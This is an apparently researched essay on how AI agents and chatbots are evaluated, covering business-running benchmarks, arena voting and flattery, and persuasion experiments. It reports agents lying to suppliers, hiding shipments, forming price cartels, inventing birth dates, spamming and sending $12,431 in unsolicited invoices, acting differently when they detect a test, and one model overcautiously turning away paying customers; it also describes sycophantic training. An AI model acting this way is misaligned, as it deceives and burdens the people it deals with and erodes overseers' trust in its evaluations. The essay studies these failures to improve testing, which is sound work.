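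Claude Fable 5.2 had apparently read part of this key. 新智元 reports that it recognized the test and recalled from the paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. The knowledge didn't help it much. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks.

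### Lies that raise the balance

Scoring by bank balance also rewards some behavior a shop owner would not want. In its September 2026 tests, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its own supplier and failed to get. The rival matched the false quote, and the model saved 35 cents a can, which counted toward its score like any other saving.

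GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, outscored both, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. It is unclear how much the other models gained from dishonesty.

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Both models were trying to make money, so that goal alone can't explain the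 cartels.

An agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently with real customers. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) argues that Claude Fable 5 found ways to excuse its own misconduct. A model that knows it is in a simulation could use the excuse that nobody gets hurt. But a model may also behave better because it thinks someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is still a reason to check whether agents behave the same way in a real shop as they do in the simulation.

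### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened the Project Vend shop in San Francisco in mid-2025. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes how the Claude agent in charge, nicknamed Claudius, bought stock, set prices, managed the money and answered customers on Slack.

The first phase lasted several weeks and lost money, which IntuitionLabs attributes to a discount scheme and other errors. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents handled tools and small tasks well but planned badly, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. The simulation had given little warning of this weakness, perhaps because it used a formula for demand, so there were no customers to persuade the agent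 to give discounts.

For the second phase, the companies changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles. The shop did much better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing well enough to become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. That is a founder's opinion of his own company's work, and confirming it would require the shop's accounts.

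Even with full accounts, it would be hard to tell what made the difference, because all four changes happened together. The newer model might have lost money with the old tools, or the old model might have made a profit with the new ones. To find out, the companies would have had to run each model with each set of tools, ideally in similar shops at the same time, and record how often staff helped. Fortune describes the shop as running without human input, which doesn't fit well with the regular interventions that Andon Labs reported in August 2025.

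### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026, agents had to come up with a business as well as run it, whereas the vending agents were given a location and a product category. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses launched on November 30 and traded for 77 hours.

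As Faisal reports, each business had an American bank account, a debit card, card payments through the company Stripe, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could also create subagents, and they had to follow four rules:

- They could not contact strangers to sell them something.
- Refunds had to be easy.
- Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- The product had to be something the customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

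All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs lists the results:

| Model | Business | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | −$64 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
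| | Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew | 0 | −$130 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | −$265 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | −$273 |
| | Giltpost | 0 | −$303 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | −$311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it sold nothing and lost an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 came second, losing an average of $203 but making 11 of the 12 sales. Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. Ranking by each model's median business gives the same order, so Claude's one expensive failure does not by itself explain why it came second. Each model ran only five businesses, though, so luck may have affected the ranking.

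Claude took in $697.91 in revenue, mostly from two businesses. Rescheck Desk sold $316 worth of energy-code reports, which builders need for permits. It spent about $450, and its revenue covered 70% of that. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two orders and spent about $841 of its $1,000 to get them.

GPT-6.2 Astra was so cautious that selling was nearly impossible. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it could have sold if it had tried harder.

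Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks on its own that the other models passed to a person. But it twice made up birth dates for sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date. Neither Gemini's conduct nor Claude's refusal counted directly in the profit figures.

Claude's behavior in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, where it placed small orders and avoided risks, would not have predicted how it spent real money. It spent about $342 per business (its losses plus its revenue), more than either rival. Gemini spent $282 and GPT-6.2 Astra spent $89.

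### Why inactivity won

A business that left its $1,000 in the bank would have broken even and beaten all 15. Andon Labs acknowledged this when it said GPT-6.2 Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The company added that the model based this more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Doing nothing was still the most profitable strategy for a contest this short, and Claude's figures show why.

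All the sales came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Claude's advertisements led to a purchase, so its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. Each click brought in an average of $1.08 and cost up to $2.64, if all of Claude's spending went to advertising. At those rates, every click added to the loss.

Businesses run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales. If Claude had matched that rate, it would have made about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill, its average loss would have dropped to about $14. That would have put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra but behind an empty website with no advertising. A competent person might well have lost money under these conditions too. The ranking has no human entry, so it doesn't show how much of the losses came from weak models and how much from the difficulty of earning back start-up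 costs in three days.

In a longer contest, early spending would have more time to pay off. Suppose a business spends $200 in its first three days and then makes $5 a day. It is $200 down when a 77-hour contest ends, breaks even about six weeks after its launch, and is $285 up after 100 days. An agent could also use the extra time to drop bad advertisements, build up reviews and win repeat customers. But if it never finds a profitable product, it will still finish behind an agent that does nothing, and by more than it would in a short contest.

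A longer test also reveals problems that a short contest misses. Customers may ask for refunds after the final balance is recorded, and a business selling Santa visits will have few buyers in January. A new business can also attract unusual attention when it opens. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a café in Stockholm, with a lease and a budget, and two weeks after the opening the payments news site PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two weeks of strong sales can't show whether customers will keep coming once the publicity fades, or whether sales will cover a year's rent and wages.

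Charging every business the same daily fee wouldn't fix the ranking, because it would lower every score by the same amount. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have come first after 77 hours. Vending-Bench 2 has a daily fee that bankrupts inactive agents, but they do badly there mainly because an agent that runs the simulated machine well can make money.

Ranking by revenue would have put Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-6.2 Astra last, but it would also reward an agent for selling $20 bills for $10. Dividing revenue by spending avoids this problem. Claude earned back 41 cents of each dollar it spent, Gemini 9 cents and GPT-6.2 Astra nothing. But this measure favors tiny businesses, since one lucky sale after $5 of advertising could outrank a company with thousands of customers.

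An evaluation could also value the whole business at the end, as the first Vending-Bench did when it counted unsold stock. After three days, Rescheck Desk had four paying customers and some evidence about which advertisements worked. A buyer might pay more for that than for a site without visitors. But someone would have to estimate the price, so the score would depend partly on that person's judgment.

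### "Make as much money as you can"

Bottleneck Labs, which publishes experiments with autonomous agents, gave its agents far fewer rules. In a July 2026 test, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app called GutCheck, a Mac, an email address and $350. The agent had 24 hours and one instruction: "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a day the agent spent looking for somewhere to advertise. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It then paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, to try to raise the user count. The campaign gave the testers an incentive to buy a subscription, so the agent was in effect paying people to become customers. It also sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tried early versions of the app.

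In the last 12 hours the agent changed the price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue.

Some of the failure came from the setup. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs had not tested it adequately. The agent also made mistakes. It didn't notice that Chrome had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash.

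The instruction was about growth rather than profit, and an agent can buy growth. Profit is harder to fake this way, because paying a tester $2 to spend $1 in the app raises users and revenue but lowers profit by $1.

In the next experiment, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven models were told, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each received $300, a Mac, a bank account, email, payment tools and 72 hours.

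Grok 4.5 started a résumé-rewriting service called ApplyBoost, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and emailed them repeatedly. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no reply. Most of the agents paused their own activity for much of the time, and one called Muse paused for more than 40 hours straight.

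The worst conduct came from Qwen 3.8, which sold reviews of public computer code. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until its email services blocked it, then switched to Stripe, which would email an invoice to anyone. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing, billing them a total of $12,350 for work it hadn't done. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales action. Grok billed another $81 the same way, bringing the total to $12,431.

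The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total and earned no outside revenue. Grok paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue total. The agents' accounts fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20.

That zero doesn't show how many people would have paid, because Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents responsible and voided every invoice after complaints about the spam. An agent that bills enough strangers may find a few who pay without checking. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, and a single payment of that size would have given it more revenue than the other six agents combined. It would then probably have ranked first if profit had been the only score.

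### Rules and instructions

Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers would have ruled out both the mass emails and the unsolicited invoices. Its agents did nothing comparable, as far as the published results show. The rules may not be the reason, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Andon Labs used newer models and gave each business more than three times as much money. Its agents also had less reason to send spam because they could reach customers through Google Ads, while the seven at Bottleneck Labs got only 76 paid advertising views in total.

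Behavior also varied widely within the Bottleneck Labs experiment. Seven models received the same open instruction, and two sent unsolicited invoices. The instruction did not rule this out, but whether it happened depended on the model and how its run unfolded. A cleaner test would run the same models with the same tools twice, once with the rules and once without.

Rules also change what a profit test measures. Without outreach, Andon Labs' agents had to depend heavily on advertising, so their results partly reflect skill at advertising. An overcautious agent may also lose sales by reading a rule too broadly, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the delivery deadline. These effects are acceptable, since an owner would want an agent that can earn money within limits. But designers have to decide what happens when an agent breaks a rule. If they only look at the balance, a violation that makes money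 improves the score. They could subtract that money, disqualify the run, or report the number of violations alongside the profit.

### What the balance leaves out

The 2,797 emails took up their recipients' time, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. If each message took ten seconds to read and delete, the total was nearly eight hours. Some recipients also had an invoice to worry about, and email companies had to deal with the complaints. An agent can increase its profit by imposing burdens like these on strangers, so a profit score gives it no reason to stop. Nobody bears these burdens in a simulation, but a model that lies to a simulated supplier may also lie to a real one.

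Computing costs are easier to measure, and they can be much larger than all the other costs. In the September experiment, the agents spent about $360 from their accounts, and Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for the models themselves. The full loss was nearly $3,200, almost nine times the loss in the agents' accounts. In the July experiment, the agent's accounts fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in the title of its write-up, probably because that figure includes computing.

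Faisal points out that Andon Labs did not publish the computing cost of Make Me a Million-Bench. Subtracting that cost could put Claude first, because GPT-6.2 Astra finished the 77 hours only about $113 per business ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra's computing could plausibly have cost that much more per business than Claude's, since a run of Vending-Bench 2 costs $706 more with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-6 Sol, another model from the same company.

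Those Vending-Bench 2 costs can't be subtracted from the score, because the $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra makes is imaginary and the $810 bill is real. The simulation's charge for tokens is also imaginary, and its fixed rate doesn't reflect the differences between models' real prices. Andon Labs therefore plots score against cost, which shows that GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of GPT-6 Astra's score for about an eighth of the price.

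The accounts should also include the cost of human work. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of GPT-6.2 Astra's 21 requests for help, at $30 an hour, that time would have cost $105, or $21 per business. This would not have changed the model's place in the ranking. But for a business that makes $5 a day, 21 such requests would use up three weeks of profit.

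## What does audience approval measure?

Asking people which of two answers they prefer is much easier than finding paying customers for a profit test. Websites called arenas have collected tens of millions of these votes to rank AI models. An arena has no answer key because visitors can ask for anything, including a poem or advice about a quarrel, and choose the winner themselves.

### Turning votes into ratings

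Researchers at UC Berkeley opened the best-known arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models labeled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

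Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that faced stronger opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks athletes and video gamers. It gives each AI model a rating R, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A program searches for the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A leads B by 100 points, A's odds of winning are 10^(100/400) ≈ 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance (1.78/2.78). A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the odds, which depend only on the gaps between ratings.

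The ratings also predict the results of matches that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind such predictions: chains of matches must connect all the models, the matches must be an unbiased sample, and preferences must be consistent. Preferences would be inconsistent if voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

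### The leading arena in 2026

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena, and the company shortened its name to Arena on January 28, 2026. Earlier that month it had raised $150 million at a valuation of about $1.7 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Sacra's investor research report *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026.

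Arena also sells private evaluations. Sacra estimates that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June, and infers that the early customers were mostly AI developers and large companies. So some of the companies whose models Arena ranks probably also pay it. Sacra argues in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that Arena has to stay neutral because its customers pay for a ranking people trust. This gives Arena a good reason to be fair, but doesn't prove that its rankings are fair.

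In June, the vendor guide Local AI Master put the top-tier models within about 55 points of each other, so the leader would beat the lowest model in that group only about 58% of the time. When gaps are this small, a slight preference for longer or friendlier answers can change the ranking.

### Length and formatting

One simple test is how well a crude rule predicts the votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which an AI model told to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with about half for a coin toss. Length therefore explains some of the votes, but other factors must explain most of the difference between winning and losing answers.

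LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the arena, describes a way to adjust for style. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry calculation as if it were another competitor:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. The program can estimate γ by comparing how often the same model wins with longer and shorter answers.

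LMSYS adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong but one gives an answer that is longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount), the longer answer has a σ(0.249), or about 56%, chance of winning. This is equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage, which is most of the June gap between the top models.

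| Model | Rank before | Rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, and the adjustment then removes credit for that step as well as for padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials, which could show the same content to different voters in different styles.

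Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusting rankings for style helps, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When they adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. But when they compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they did not find that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see which results depend on style.

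The effects on a single vote were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, or about a 52.6% chance in an otherwise even match. A more varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds. Varied vocabulary is harder to dismiss as decoration than bold text, since better writers often use it.

Tone also affects how people vote. In Arena's own analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate that a 100-point rating lead gives a model. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

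Voters can also miss errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject can easily see a grammatical mistake but may be unable to recognize a false date.

### Flattery

Agreeing with a user is often right. To separate justified agreement from flattery, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority label of human reviewers on 92% of 299 test items.

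In 12,759 Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing answer 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. The gap of 8.6 percentage points is small, and part of it is harmless, because voters also preferred agreement when the user had the facts right.

The gap grew to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. On such claims, it was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's preference data, where paid workers chose the more helpful reply. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from five countries to study different values, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These results make it hard to blame flattery on human judgment in general. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so we can't tell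 from this comparison how much of the contrast comes from the voters.

### Who votes, and when

LMArena's voters choose to visit the site. In the platform's early data, their votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but average agreement can hide differences between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds substantial differences among the voters, with some groups preferring one model and others another.

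A designer can solve the problem of self-selection by recruiting the audience. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to judge 28 models. It sampled 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. However, a paid participant may care less about the answer than someone who came with a real question.

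The same voters can also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, showed the same change. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty.

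The rankings did not drift in the same way. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model in August 2024 would have scored 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gain of about 220 points. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% at the beginning to 20.6% at the end.

A company that tracked only satisfaction would have missed nearly all of this progress. An evaluation in which people judge whether an answer is acceptable therefore needs some unchanged models for comparison. When Chen and colleagues corrected for the rising standard using votes on other unchanged models, the average monthly increase fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

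### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines what developers can do before their Chatbot Arena scores become public. Singh and colleagues examined data from about two million matches between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models shortly before releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

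Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the model versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlap, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

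The benefit depends on how noisy the ratings are. The two copies' ratings had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. A developer who tested 27 identical copies could then expect the best to score about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error would be nearer 6 points and the benefit smaller.

Singh and colleagues' simulation is less helpful. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that both figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

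New votes can remove the effect of luck, but a real difference in popularity will remain. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. A developer who keeps the first is probably keeping the version that voters prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, saying in a post on X quoted by The Logic that the tests help developers find the version its community likes best. That is reasonable if the aim is to please the community. But if users take the ranking as a guide to accuracy, private testing lets a developer look for whatever wins votes and present it as an improvement.

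People may be voting on a different version of a model from the one they can use. Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, ranked second in April 2025, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports one explanation, that Meta had submitted a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

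Singh and colleagues also objected to how the arena shared its prompts and votes, which developers can use for training. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

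Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product. Arena also denied favoring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It did agree to a useful change: if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

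### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when developers also train a model on approval. OpenAI combined several changes in the update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished the release on April 25. By April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering people, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day.

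OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had not fully realized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

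That trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as part of the training. If training makes a model more flattering because users reward flattery, a second group of users will probably reward it too. A useful check would have tested something else, such as whether the model corrected people who were wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

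It is less certain how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found some support for this effect of memory in a test of 14 models. Putting a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

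OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People give a thumbs-up within seconds, before they have acted on the advice. Their approval may not predict a later benefit, which matters for any outcome that takes months or years to arrive.

### When approval costs something

Voters in an arena face no consequence for choosing the wrong answer, and they may never use either one. Some designs attach a small consequence to the choice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that nudges users to continue their conversation with the model they preferred. Someone who chooses a charming but useless answer may then have to work with the model that wrote it.

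Money is a stronger test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 2,888 people online, gave each a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Chance decided whom they talked to:

- 1,528 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve.
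- 1,019 people talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.
- 341 people talked to an AI about an unrelated, neutral topic.

Donations in the third group show how much people would have given anyway. Compared with that group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The AI's effect was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the canvassers'. In the first version of the study, from June 2026, it was nearly three times as large.

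The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio. Its interval runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI would look about seven times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 3 pence, and about twice as effective if it were 11 pence.

The experiment was a strict test in that the canvassers had a week's notice of the topics in an earlier round, earned £140 an hour and could win prizes. But the setting was artificial. The canvassers had to type without copying and pasting, although they usually talk to people face to face, and the donors were giving away a bonus they had just received, not their own savings. At £140 an hour, a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 7 pence. The experiment measured influence over a small decision, so a charity would need other evidence before replacing its canvassers.

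The effect also didn't last. When the researchers gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

In this case, stated approval and costly behavior both favored the AI. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about the conversation, including whether it had given useful information about the charity's impact. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, AI also beat canvassers from the same firm, but by a smaller ratio. It moved opinions by about 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers. The models and instructions differed, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated, so a designer can't assume one will predict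 the other.

### What a donation or a subscription can reveal

A donation shows that someone preferred giving the money to keeping it, at least at that moment, while a click shows only that something caught their attention. A paid subscription is stronger evidence that people value a product, especially if they keep paying after they have had time to use it, although some subscribers forget to cancel. Newsletter sign-ups, one of the goals in the AI Village, fall between clicks and paid subscriptions, since free subscribers only have to give an email address and accept more email.

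Counts of these actions also include people who would have acted anyway. If an agent's newsletter gains 100 subscribers, 80 of them may have already been looking for one like it. Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how many people would have acted anyway because they had a control group. Most live tests have no control group, so their totals mix the agent's influence with existing interest.

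People can be mistaken even when they act at their own expense. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. If the same is true of fundraising, an agent that invents statistics could raise as much as an honest one. An evaluator couldn't tell the two agents apart by the amount raised, just as one couldn't tell from a vending agent's bank balance that it had lied to a supplier.

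The designer of a test has to decide whether it is meant to measure persuasion. For an AI fundraiser, persuasion is part of what the test should measure, along with honesty and respect for people who say no. For a tutor or a medical assistant, persuasion is useful only when the advice is right, and skill at persuasion makes bad advice more dangerous. A test could record what the audience does, have someone check the agent's claims, and report the two scores separately.

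*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that arenas measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. But votes still partly reflect quality. The crowd's early votes agreed with those of experts, and in the French data, style-adjusted ratings correlated strongly with the originals (0.93). The criticism is stronger for questions that voters find harder to judge.

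### Entertainment and advice

Sometimes approval is itself the goal. If people laugh at a joke, it worked, and a more expert judge could not reveal some hidden fact about its quality. A textbook chapter from Manning makes this case for style in general, arguing that training on human preferences would still be valuable to users if it only made models more fun to talk to.

The audience has to be the right one, and one evening's reaction may not be enough to judge by. A story that wins votes from programmers may bore children, and a joke format that delights people in the first week can be tiresome by the fourth. Judges and prizes offer another kind of verdict, but a comedy writer who wants to please the public can reasonably start with audience reactions.

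When people ask for advice, their approval is only a proxy for whether the advice is correct. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous wants a correct answer, but may vote for a warm, well-formatted "no" even if the mole is cancerous. Approval can still show whether the answer was clear and whether the person felt able to ask more. It is a better guide to correctness when users can check the answer before they vote, for example by running code.

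The same feature can therefore be part of an answer's quality in one task and distort the vote in another. A visitor who asks a chatbot for a cruel joke at their own expense has good reason to vote for the harshest answer. A visitor who asks whether to quit their job may vote for the most encouraging answer, and won't know for months whether it was good advice.

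## When can an outside gatekeeper, a proof or a lab test give the verdict?

A person who can't find an answer can sometimes still check one. To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, someone working by hand might try 22 prime numbers before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. When checking is much easier than finding, test designers can set problems that they can't solve themselves.

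Sometimes an institution that already rejects bad work, such as an app store or a journal, can check an AI's output. In other cases a program or a laboratory can.

### An agent in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues had an agent submit a breathing-exercise app to Apple. The app was deliberately simple because they wanted to test whether an agent could handle the bureaucratic side of publishing software, which coding benchmarks leave out. The work included security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and any correspondence with reviewers. The test would succeed if the app reached the store. As a secondary measure, they counted how often a person had to step in.

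The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts for Gmail, GitHub and Apple's developer program. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, though it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs without penalty. Knowing this could change its behavior, but that matters less in a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can.

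The agent built the app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Building and submitting it cost $25 in computing, and checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975 more. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed these checks to subagents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

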